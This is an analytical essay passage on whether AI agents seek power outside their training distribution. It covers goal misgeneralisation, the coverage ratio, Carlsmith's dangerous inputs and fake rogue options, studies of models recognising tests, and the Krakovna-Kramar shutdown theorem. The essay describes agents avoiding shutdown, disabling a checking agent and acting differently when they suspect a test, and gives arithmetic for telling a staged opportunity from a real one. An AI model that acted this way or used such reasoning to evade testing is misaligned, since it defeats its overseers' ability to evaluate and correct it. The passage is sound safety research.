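An agent can leave its training states most directly when someone gives it new options. If the firm lets the purchasing agent sign contracts or write to other departments, the agent can reach states it could not during training. The agent can also gain options by getting better at finding plans, for example if the firm replaces the underlying model with a more capable one or gives the agent more time to think about each decision.

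Since the new options were not part of training, the agent has not learned from experience whether to use them or leave them alone. If it is inclined to seek power by widening its options, it will favour the new ones that open up still more. Once the firm has taken the agent outside its training states, the agent may therefore move further from them on its own.

Even a moderate inclination compounds over several steps. Suppose each new permission gives the agent ten options, one of which leads to another permission. An agent that chooses at random will take that option at three successive choices in 1 run out of 1,000. An agent that takes it 30% of the time will do so in 27 runs out of 1,000, and one that takes it 90% of the time will do so in 729.

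Tarsney's results imply that the strength of an agent's inclination to seek power depends on its goal and on which options each step closes off. Unlike chance or compounding mistakes, power-seeking leads the agent in a particular direction, towards positions from which it can do more.

### More options, more problems

*Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website that published explanations of AI alignment, gives reasons to expect that an agent will use new options badly. Its example is an AI system whose goal is to make people smile. While the system is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Once it controls simple robots, it discovers that it can tickle people, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Later it learns from Wikipedia about heroin, which satisfies its definition of happiness far better than good service does. The robots are a new material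 capability and heroin is a new idea. In both cases, the system still chooses whatever scores best, but that is no longer what people want.

The article puts this as an inequality. U is the AI's utility function, which measures how well an outcome satisfies its goal, and V measures what people truly value. V is set so that 0 is the value of never running the AI. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that the AI can come up with at first, and Π₂ is the wider set that it can come up with later. Let π₁ be the policy it finds in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the one it finds in Π₂. Leaving out whose expectations are involved, "more options, more problems" means that

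E[V | π₁] > 0 > E[V | π₂]

In words, the policy that best serves the AI's goal is better than having no AI while the choice is narrow, and worse than having no AI once the choice is wide. In the full version, the programmers and the AI both expect a good outcome from π₁ at the earlier time. (If the AI already expected a bad one, the article would call the case a *treacherous turn*.)

Having more options can't lower the highest expected U as long as the old policies remain available and the AI judges them as before, so by the AI's own standard nothing has gone wrong. The purchasing agent example, which uses invented numbers, shows how U can rise while V falls. The goal in this example is to close requests without a dispute.

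| Policy | Requests closed without dispute (U) | Value to the firm (V) | Needs control of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the right item at a fair price | 95% | +10 | No |
| Buy the cheapest item | 70% | −2 | No |
| Tell the invoice-checking agent to stop flagging mismatches | 98% | −20 | Yes |
| Forbid departments to request anything unusual | 99% | −30 | Yes |

The agent chooses the first policy, which is also best for the firm, when it handles small orders, but it chooses the last policy when it controls the budget.

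The inequality describes only a possibility. If the agent had learned the right goal, U would rank policies as V does, and more options could only help. Arbital gives several reasons why U and V might diverge as options multiply. The training data may have produced a goal that fits only the options available at the time. The developers may have blocked one expression of an underlying tendency, which then appears in another form, as when heroin replaced tickling. And if U is an imperfect model of V, choosing the highest U tends to select options where U overestimates V. The article calls this effect Goodhart's Curse and expects it to be worse with a wider choice.

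Goodhart's Curse can explain why the option with the highest U disappoints, but on its own it does less to explain why that option would be disastrous. If the errors in U are independent of V and follow the same distribution for every option, choosing the highest U is on average at least as good for V as choosing at random. For the optimum to become harmful, the new options that score best must tend to do so at the expense of what people want. This is plausible for the smile-maker, because drugging people is an easier way to produce smiles than helping them, and for the purchasing agent, because stopping complaints is easier than meeting every need. But it depends on the goal and the options, and it could be false for an agent whose learned goal is only slightly wrong.

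The article also considers whether testing a weak system could settle the matter. Samples from one distribution support statistical guarantees about further samples from that distribution, but not about samples from a different one. Results from a similar distribution can still be informative, and the article accepts that a general doubt about induction would not be a good reason for worry. A more specific reason is that a stronger system has more options, so the best-scoring policy may be one that was not available when the developers ran their tests.

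### Changing the inputs to raise the score

An agent may also leave its training states because doing so directly improves its score. For example, a system that recommends news can predict clicks more accurately either by learning what its users like or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike investigated when learning algorithms take the second route. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with ample capacity and training. A developer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden.

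The researchers built two very simple tests. In one, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the expected error at the next step. This benefits a patient algorithm if that variance is greater than 0.25. An algorithm fails the test to the extent that it accepts more error now to reduce its error later.

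The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. These are its rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. With the discount rate set to 0, the agent should care only about its current reward and always defect. Cooperating would mean that it was giving up current reward to improve its own future inputs.

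Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. But large populations often failed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Shorter intervals between replacements made failure more common. One reason is that each learner optimises only for the present step, but selection compares learners when some are already benefiting from their earlier actions. Selection can therefore favour learners that invest in the future, even when the developers have designed every learner to ignore the future.

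Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, could fail without any such selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory; without them, it always learned to defect.

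The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click on. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 learners. Population-based training made the networks learn faster and predict more accurately, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

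Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because the researchers built it into the simulation. To isolate the effect of selection, they compared learners with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with more shift only above 60% accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the opportunity. A remedy called context swapping keeps moving learners between copies of the environment so that they can't benefit from the effects of their own earlier actions. It largely worked in the two simple tests but did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation.

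A firm could create a similar selection effect by accident. Suppose it trains each version of the purchasing agent to optimize only the current order, but every quarter it keeps the version with the fewest disputes. It may keep a version whose early decisions discouraged the most demanding departments from making requests.

These experiments are not about power, and the shift in them differs from the one that power-seeking would cause. In the news simulation, the recommender earns reward by changing its users, because an easier audience raises its score. It moves towards inputs that it handles well by its own measure. A power-seeking agent that gains a larger budget wants what the budget can buy. The unfamiliar decisions that come with the budget are a by-product, and the agent may handle them badly.

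An agent that foresees this has a reason to hold back, since its mistakes could also set back its own goal. That might slow a cautious power-seeker, but it wouldn't protect the firm from an agent that was competent in its new position and had the wrong goal.

### The coverage ratio

How much good performance in training says about performance in use depends on how often the agent visits each state in the two settings. Let d_train(s) be the share of its steps that the agent spends in state s during training, and d_use(s) the share it spends there in use. The *coverage ratio* of the state is d_use(s)/d_train(s). If e(s) is the probability that the agent chooses wrongly in state s, its average error in use is

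Σ d_use(s) · e(s) = Σ [d_use(s)/d_train(s)] · d_train(s) · e(s)

Replacing every ratio by the largest one, C, can only make the sum on the right larger or leave it unchanged. What remains is C times the average training error, so

average error in use ≤ C × average training error

If neither the policy nor the environment changes, every ratio is 1 and the training error carries over exactly. But if the agent visits a state during deployment that it never visited in training, the ratio for that state is infinite and the bound gives no information.

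The guarantee can disappear even for states that occurred in training. Suppose the purchasing agent dealt with a multi-year contract once in 1,000 steps during training and now deals with one in every five steps. The ratio is 0.2/0.001 = 200. With a training error of 1%, the bound allows an error of 200% in use, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee an error below 10%, the training error would have to be below 0.05%.

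The agent could have got every contract wrong in training, and this would have added only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, which the firm could easily have overlooked. In use, the same flaw would produce an error rate of 20%. If the firm also knows that every other state has a ratio of about 0.8, it can tighten its upper limit on the overall error rate to roughly 21%, but almost all of that would be errors on contracts.

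Power-seeking can raise the ratio very quickly for states that lie several steps away. In the example of successive permissions, suppose the agent took the widening option one time in ten during training but now takes it nine times in ten, perhaps because the firm has installed a better planner. It then gets through all three steps 729 times as often as before. The developers would have seen the resulting position in training, but far too rarely to learn much about it from their average error rate.

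A high ratio allows for errors but does not make them likely. The bound treats each state as if the agent learned about it separately, but a well-trained agent may handle long contracts correctly because they resemble short ones. The ratio also depends on which states count as the same. The exact combination of stock, prices and open requests almost never recurs, so if each combination counts as a separate state, the purchasing agent is almost always in a new state and nearly every ratio is infinite. To get a useful number, someone has to group states that differ only in trivial ways, which means deciding which differences matter before seeing how the agent responds to them. The firm also can't look up how often each group will occur in use, because that depends partly on the agent's decisions.

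## Whether powerful positions are missing from training

A firm that promotes its AI purchasing agent gives it more power, but the new role is unfamiliar only if the agent's training didn't cover it. The second premise depends on training usually leaving such roles out. This is easy to accept without much thought, because a powerful position also sounds new, momentous and hard to leave.

### Four properties that can come apart

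A position can give an agent many options, let a single action have large effects, make those effects hard to reverse, and be unfamiliar to the agent. None of these properties guarantees any of the others.

A chess program that is a queen ahead has power over the result because it has many ways to win. But it has practised thousands of similar positions, and the game affects nothing outside the board. Now suppose a bug corrupts the purchasing agent's training simulator, so that the warehouse contains minus 400 boxes of screws and every supplier has the same name. The agent has never seen anything like this and may place a nonsensical order, but no real supplier will receive it.

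An agent in charge of a missile launch button can only press it or leave it alone, and pressing it could start a war. The agent may still be familiar with this position if it has been through hundreds of realistic drills. Turner and colleagues' formula for power doesn't account for the size of an action's effects. With uniformly random rewards, it therefore gives an agent with this one choice less power (2/3) than an agent that must make a single, permanent choice among 99 brands of pencil (99/100).

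An action can also be irreversible but have little effect, or have large effects but be reversible. If the purchasing agent deletes the only copy of an old price list that nobody needs, the list is gone for good, but the loss doesn't matter. If it changes the default supplier for the whole firm, every department will notice, but a manager can change the setting back the next morning.

| Position | Many options | Large effects | Unfamiliar | Hard to reverse |
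|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program in a winning position | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent in a corrupted simulator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent at a launch button, after many drills | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent deleting an old price list | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent changing the default supplier | No | Yes | No | No |

The theorems about instrumental convergence are mainly about options. An agent that seeks options has no special reason to seek control of the launch button, unless it could use the button to get something else. The chess program shows that an agent can have a lot of power in states it knows well. If powerful positions are usually unfamiliar, the reason must be how developers train agents.

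### Why training would leave them out

Some powerful positions are rare. After ten years, a firm that places 20,000 orders and sets one budget each year has records of 200,000 orders and ten budgets. An agent that trains on these records will see very few examples of setting budgets, and its coverage ratio for that work will be high if it is later promoted to do it.

Other positions take too much time or money to practise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), mentions tasks that take many months to complete and assess, and tasks that need extremely expensive infrastructure. Developers may be able to give an AI system a few such tasks but not enough to train on. He also points out that some situations don't exist yet. Nobody can currently test how a system would behave in a world with a cure for cancer, or if it were much more intelligent than it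 is.

Finally, some positions are too dangerous to create for practice. This reason supports the premise best, because it applies to exactly the positions where an agent could do a lot of harm. Rarity, cost and non-existence also keep many positions that involve no power out of training. For example, a ten-year soil experiment is as hard to practise as a ten-year supply contract. A developer with enough money can also make up for rarity by inventing thousands of budgets for the agent to manage.

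### Generalizing without room for mistakes

Carlsmith's essay is mostly about the danger of practice. He uses *input* for the whole situation in which an AI system makes a choice. A *dangerous input* gives the system a real option to go rogue successfully, for example by taking over the world. In a talk based on the essay, he sets the threshold at an option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering all of humanity. All other inputs are safe. An input can be safe because the system is too weak to do much harm, or because developers have restricted a capable system's options, for example by keeping it in a closed training environment.

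Developers can't directly test whether a system will reject a dangerous option, since the test would create the risk they want to rule out. If the system took over, they could not retrain it and try again. So they have to train and test it on safe inputs, and it has to behave well on dangerous ones the first time. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The same problem recurs with later systems and new sets of dangerous options, although one success is some evidence that the method works.

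Carlsmith does not think this is necessarily very difficult. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one. Engineers also got the first crewed Moon landing right, after many tests of other kinds. But with advanced AI, developers may be unable to judge complicated behaviour even on safe inputs, and the system may be trying to mislead them.

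The number of safe inputs also shrinks as systems become more capable, unless developers restrict the systems' options to match. A conversation with a human tester is a safe input for a weak system, but might not be for a superintelligence that is very good at manipulation. A system that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most of today's cybersecurity. In the extreme case, developers would have no safe way to study a system at a new level of capability before it had dangerous options.

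The firm could face a mild version of this problem. It can give a clumsy agent a live email account and see whether it lies to suppliers, but the same test might cost the firm a lot of money with an agent that can write convincing false invoices.

However, most powerful positions are not dangerous in Carlsmith's sense. After a bad contract, the firm loses money, but it can retrain the agent and try again. It can also raise the spending limit in small steps and train the agent on its experience at each step, so that no new position differs much from the last. Danger therefore makes moderate power expensive to practise, but it rules out practice only where a single failure would leave the developers unable to correct the system.

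Carlsmith recommends that developers increase a system's capabilities while it still has only safe inputs, test it thoroughly, and only then give it dangerous options. He compares giving it those options to giving a person who seems very nice the chance to kill you and steal your money. It would be harder to predict what the person would do if they had just taken a new drug that enhances intelligence.

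### The inputs an agent actually meets

A system has to behave well on the inputs it would encounter in use, not on every dangerous input anyone can imagine. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), limits its premise about the difficulty of alignment to "any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he compares the problem to recognizing cats in pictures. Image classifiers still make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data.

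This is a fair point against anyone who argues only that a system will misbehave somewhere. But while a classifier's answers usually have little influence on which pictures it sees next, an agent's decisions help determine which positions it reaches. An agent that seeks power will reach more positions where it could do harm.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of behaving badly in each dangerous position it faces, independently of the others. If it faces 20 of them, the chance of at least one failure is 18%. If it gains enough influence to face 200, the chance is 87%. The failures would probably be correlated, since the same flaw could affect many positions. These figures therefore illustrate only the direction of the effect.

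An agent's good decisions can also keep it out of dangerous positions. Carlsmith makes this point about an AI system that could escape from its developers and improve itself until it became a superintelligence. If the system rejects the first step, it never reaches the later positions, so the developers don't need to ensure that a superintelligent version would behave well.

This works when the first step is recognizably wrong, as an escape would be. But a request for a larger budget is ordinary, and the purchasing agent can stop before it reaches a position where it can't be trusted only if the agent or its manager notices that the request leads there.

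### Why breadth might be enough

Today's language-model agents start with knowledge that agents in small video games lack, because developers first train the underlying model to predict an enormous amount of human text. That text discusses power at length, including embezzling treasurers, generals who refused to stage a coup, and the rules organizations use to control their managers. Training on it may make a powerful position less unfamiliar when the agent gets there, though describing a position in the text doesn't make it a training state.

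Carlsmith argues that this early training gives models human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape their motives, so those motives are more likely to involve these concepts. He accepts that a model could understand honesty fully and not care about it. He also thinks current models' good behaviour carries over fairly well to inputs at least somewhat outside their training, and that people who count strange failures as evidence of danger should count these successes too.

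Thorstad accepts that goals may misgeneralize to some degree, but expects such errors to become less likely and more limited in range as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, much as they do in humans. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do the same. It answered that it would not, because the game gives points for opened chests.

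GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests. GPT-4o referred to the rules of the game, whereas the simple agent had to work out what mattered from its rewards. A model can also give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently during a long task. Thorstad's broader point remains plausible, though, since a model that understands what its developers want can go wrong in at least one fewer way than an agent that doesn't.

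How much varied training helps depends on what varies. In CoinRun, highly varied levels did not stop the agent from learning the wrong goal, but varying the coin's position in just 2% of them made a large difference. Training the purchasing agent on another 10,000 kinds of spare part would probably add little, because a buyer would still check every order. Practice in a position where it could rewrite the rules on what departments may request would help much more. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun result carries over to agents of this kind. If it does, even a small share of such practice might be enough, and the rarity of powerful positions would be less of a problem.

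New positions may also resemble old ones in the ways that matter. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, the system could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with most of its tasks, but the developers train it not to. To find out whether it will leave the button alone when it first meets Dolphins fans, they can also keep fans of several other teams out of training and test the system with those fans first. If it behaves well with each new group, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, the developers have little reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans.

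The firm could do the same with spending limits by training its agent on budgets of up to €5,000 and testing it at €50,000. The method works to the extent that the jumps the firm can test resemble the one it cares about. Carlsmith doubts that the jump to dangerous inputs will resemble the others closely enough. For example, developers can study in safe settings whether power corrupts an agent, but they may miss something that occurs only with real power. The firm would likewise learn little from a test at €50,000 about how an agent behaves when it controls the people or programs that check it.

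### Simulated positions of power

If a position is too dangerous to create, developers can try to simulate it, both to train the agent in it and to test what the agent does there.

Carlsmith uses the term *fake rogue option* for a situation that leads a system to believe it faces a dangerous input when it doesn't. If developers could produce these reliably, they would have solved much of the problem of generalizing without room for mistakes. The usual worry is that a system smarter than its testers will recognize the deception and wait for a real opportunity. Some situations are also much harder for developers to fake than for the system to check. To simulate a world with far more advanced technology, for example, developers may have to show the system results that nobody can produce yet.

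Carlsmith suggests that instead of building an elaborate fake environment, developers might directly alter the system's internal picture of the world, which would be like inducing a hallucination. He doesn't think they can rely on this.

The value of a fake opportunity depends on how well the system can distinguish it from a real one. Suppose developers stage 1,000 fake opportunities for every real one. A system that can't tell them apart should assume any given opportunity is fake, which gives it a reason to behave well even when the opportunity is real. Suppose the system then notices a clue that appears in 99% of real opportunities and 1% of fakes. An opportunity with this clue still has only a 9% chance of being real, but a second, independent clue of the same quality raises the chance to 91%.

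Whether a system can recognise a test matters less if it has learned the wrong goal but has no reason to hide it. The purchasing agent would probably tell a simulated invoice-checking agent to stop flagging mismatches, just as it would tell a real one, if the simulation allowed it. But even a system without a hidden goal can behave differently when it learns that someone is testing it.

### How well models recognize tests

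In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models distinguish tests from real use when asked to. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, including chats and longer coding tasks. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the main purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

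The researchers report the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly would give 1. For the 12 models, this probability was between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
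|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

These scores depend partly on the choice of records, because every model in a further comparison rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models. The scores also don't measure how often a model would consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat their method as giving an upper limit on that frequency, assuming the models answer honestly.

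Evidence about unprompted suspicion varies widely by setting. *SayDo* (2026) tested the safety of language models in single answers and in continuous control of a robot. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-answer cases but only 6% of robot-control cases. Most of these cases of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one case, however, a model noted that the right response in a test might be to refuse, then poured the liquid as instructed.

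*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examined an Anthropic model alongside others, found much more frequent suspicion of a different kind. Most of the models, in a majority of their runs in simulated environments, considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. According to the investigation, this could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks nothing is real may misbehave more than in actual use because it expects no consequences, while one that recognizes a test of its alignment may behave better than usual.

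*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that mentioning a test can change decisions with large effects. Chupilkin told 20 language models that they led a country and asked how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war. Like the launch button, this is a position with few options and very large effects. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model judged every scenario ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it.

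The sentence reduced the average willingness to go to war from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.83 to 0.06. The sentence also changed the most influential factor, which had been the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models and became civilian victims for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and domestic support, and to a lesser extent because they consistently gave more weight to civilians.

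As Chupilkin says, this doesn't establish that any model was being deceptive. The models were told in the prompt that it was a test, so they didn't have to recognize one, and they may have read the mention of human values as a hint about how to answer. They also only gave a number, and didn't start even a simulated war. But the result suggests that models may behave well in simulated positions of power partly because they see signs of a test.

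Recognizing a test doesn't always have this effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A developer who knows only that a model can spot tests therefore doesn't know how far to discount its good results.

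Developers can also make their simulations more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) presents two ways to do this. In the first, the simulator drafts several possible next events, improves them using advice on realism from a copy of the model under test, and continues with the one that looks most like real use. The second places the model inside software that imitates the tools it would have in real coding work. Combining the two made the simulations harder to distinguish from real use than either did alone. But developers can base a coding simulation on plenty of real work, while they have no real examples of a position of power that no AI system has ever held. A convincing simulation of such a position may still leave out the feature that would have changed the agent's choice.

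## What a learned goal does where training left it open

Suppose the purchasing agent runs the annual budget, a role that neither its training nor any simulation prepared it for. The argument's third premise is that training doesn't determine what the agent's goal requires in that role. Krakovna and Kramar turned this premise into a theorem about one decision, whether an agent in an unfamiliar state will shut down when it has the option.

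### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a training-compatible goal, one under which its behaviour in the training states is optimal. They also assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any such goal.

On their account, a goal compatible with training stays compatible if we swap the rewards it assigns to two states the agent never visited in training. So if the agent never controlled the budget or was switched off in training, a goal that assigns 10 to controlling the budget and 4 to being switched off is as likely as one with those numbers swapped.

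This works only for states the agent couldn't reach during training. Suppose the purchasing agent could have taken over the budget during training by pressing a button, but never did. A goal with an enormous reward for controlling the budget would have made pressing the button the best action, so that goal doesn't fit what the agent did. The paper doesn't list this condition among its assumptions. CoinRun meets it, because no action could have moved the coin. The condition also holds for positions that only a promotion or a new tool could open, but not for those the agent turned down every day.

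### The shutdown theorem

The theorem starts with an agent in an unfamiliar state where one of its actions is to shut down. For the purchasing agent, this might be when the finance director first asks it to hand over the budget and switch itself off. Shutting down always leads to a final state, where the agent collects one last reward. Every other action leads to more unfamiliar states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can return to them again and again.

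The value of a recurrent state depends on how soon and how often the agent can be there. Krakovna and Kramar measure this with a discounted visit count, V. A visit at step t adds γ^(t−1) to the count, where γ is the discount rate. Shutdown happens once, at step 1, so its count is 1. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a compatible goal makes shutdown the best option. The agent could instead have kept returning to some recurrent state and earned at least V times that state's reward. The reward for shutdown must therefore be at least V times as high as the reward for the recurrent state.
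2. If V is greater than 1, shutdown has the higher reward of the two.
3. Now swap the two rewards. The agent can collect the lower one once by shutting down, or the higher one V times by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.
4. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal is compatible as well.
5. If n recurrent states have a V above 1, there are n such swaps, and no two of them ever produce the same goal.

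So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. Leaving aside goals that make the agent indifferent, at least n/(n + 1) of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the purchasing agent can refuse the request and, one step later, settle permanently into one of three roles: managing the budget, negotiating contracts or supervising other agents. It reaches its role at step 2 and stays there, so

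V = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

This is greater than 1 when γ exceeds 0.5. All three roles then qualify, so n is 3 and at least 3/4 of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

A small example shows why the theorem gives only a minimum. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 4, 3 and 1 to shutdown and the three roles, if the step in between has a reward of 0.

| Discount rate γ | Visit count of each role | Orders in which the agent shuts down |
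|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 18 of 24 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 of 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 of 24 |

With a discount factor of 0.6, the agent shuts down only if shutdown has the reward of 10, because the best role is then worth 1.5 × 4 = 6. At 0.9, the same role is worth 9 × 4 = 36, so the agent never shuts down. At 0.2, the agent discounts future rewards so heavily that it usually prefers the immediate reward for shutting down, and the theorem doesn't apply.

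An agent has to be more patient if the roles are further away. Its discount rate γ must exceed about 0.62 if the agent reaches the roles at the third step, 0.82 at the tenth and 0.97 at the hundredth. Every recurrent state the agent can reach qualifies if γ is close enough to 1.

The fraction n/(n + 1) is also the power of a state from which an agent can reach n end states with uniformly random rewards. The values match because the average of the highest of n such draws equals the chance that one more draw, here the reward for shutdown, falls below the highest of the n.

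### How the agent gets there

The proof starts with the agent already in the unfamiliar state and gives no reason to think that it would go there. The condition about reach makes this harder to show, because if the agent could have got there from its training states by its own actions, training would already have ruled out many of the goals that make the state attractive. The theorem fits best when something else brings the agent there, such as a promotion or a new tool. It therefore supports the third premise but not the second, that power-seeking leads agents out of their training states.

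"Avoiding shutdown" is also broad here, covering every action except shutting down immediately. It includes both an agent that finishes its current order and then switches itself off and one that locks the finance director out of the system.

### Rewards below zero and practice at shutting down

The proof depends on no state having a negative reward. If the four rewards in the example are −10, −4, −3 and −1, an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 shuts down in 18 of the 24 orders, because it receives the negative reward for shutting down only once but receives the negative reward for a role at every step. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier design in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of 0. Such an agent switches itself off as soon as it can, which makes it fairly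 safe but not very useful.

Training on small orders doesn't determine which case applies to the purchasing agent. If the agent learned to count every dispute as −1 and everything else as 0, it has no reason to avoid being switched off, because it has no disputes while it is off. If it learned to count every closed request as +1, it does have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then close no more requests.

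The model also gives the agent the reward for shutdown only once. If the agent kept receiving that reward at every later step, as it does in an end state in Turner and colleagues' model, it would shut down in 6 of the 24 orders at a discount rate of 0.9, instead of none, and would still avoid shutdown in the other 18.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent never experienced shutdown in training. A firm can make this assumption false by including many shutdown requests in training, which would be cheap. The counting argument then fails, because a swap would change a reward that training helped set. But the agent might still avoid shutdown. Suppose training fixes the reward for shutdown at 10 and leaves the three roles with rewards of 4, 3 and 1 in some order. The agent then always shuts down if its discount rate is 0.6 and never does if it is 0.9.

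The proof also assumes that the agent can't return from the new state to any training state. This will rarely be true of a promoted agent, since an agent that runs a budget can still order screws. A weaker assumption seems to be enough, because the swaps work as long as shutdown and the recurrent states are new. Krakovna thinks future work could weaken the assumption.

### Turner's exchange with Krakovna

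The exact share of n/(n + 1) depends on every compatible goal being equally likely. Alexander Turner, who was lead author on the original power theorems, rejected this assumption in an online exchange with Krakovna. He said it makes the result inapplicable to the networks he cares about, such as large language models. Krakovna replied that the theorem assumes standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant for language models, though some version might hold for those that have been fine-tuned, or trained further for particular behaviour.

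Turner answered that he could see no formal assumption that excludes fine-tuning. After someone raised the point privately, he conceded that fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, while the theorem has no such penalty. Under this penalty, a model's earlier habits help determine what it does in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover, so its possible goals there are not equally likely.

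Turner also objected to describing trained networks as pursuing reward functions. He sees a reward function as a tool for adjusting a network, and thinks there was never a good reason to expect the network to maximize one. Another participant replied that a policy can be optimal for some reward function without containing a representation of it. Krakovna agreed that the theorem requires only this kind of optimality.

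Turner's best evidence came from studying maze agents of the kind that Langosco and colleagues trained, which steer a mouse towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in a small area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agents tended to go to the top right and then look for cheese there, as Turner had predicted. A vast number of goals fit the training, including one that rewards only the bottom left square in any new maze. If training had picked one of these goals at random, the agents would almost never have done anything sensible once the cheese was elsewhere.

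Krakovna accepted that the set of compatible goals doesn't predict how a network will generalize, but argued that it can predict a tendency to seek power, because the kinds of motives Turner described would often favour power too. Turner also expects instrumental convergence in agents with such motives, but he doesn't think the theorem is a valid argument for it.

An agent can strongly favour one of two goals that fit its training equally well, as a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. The agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which was consistent with both "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line". When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked its way.

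If training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each goal produced by a swap, the theorem's minimum share that avoids shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + k). With three recurrent states (n = 3) and k = 27, it falls from 75% to 10%. A bias in the other direction would raise it. The theorem does not determine k, which depends on the learning algorithm and on what the agent practised.

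### The albino snake

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a reason to expect k to be large in the cases that matter. His example is a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake. Most people would walk away, even if they had never been in this situation. They could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but these options hardly lower the chance that they will walk away. If every goal that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, that chance would be at most one half and would fall quickly with each new option.

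People do better than this because they have learned about theft and snakes in general. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn to represent the relevant features of a situation, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. He doesn't claim that models are perfect in new situations, but he thinks an agent with experience of similar requests could work out that it should honour this one, particularly if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

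He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that their shutdown setting is common or involves anything catastrophic. He accepts that current training may provide too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and he welcomes proposals to add more. But such a gap would be a problem with what training contains, and the theorem was not meant to show that it exists.

The objection is convincing against the exact share, but less reassuring about how the agent will behave, because learning from similar cases can also spread a mistake. The CoinRun agent ran to the right in new levels, much as it had in old ones. The mouse in the maze also followed its training and went to the wrong corner. So an agent's behaviour in a new situation is much more orderly than a random draw would suggest, but it may follow from a feature that the developers never intended to teach.

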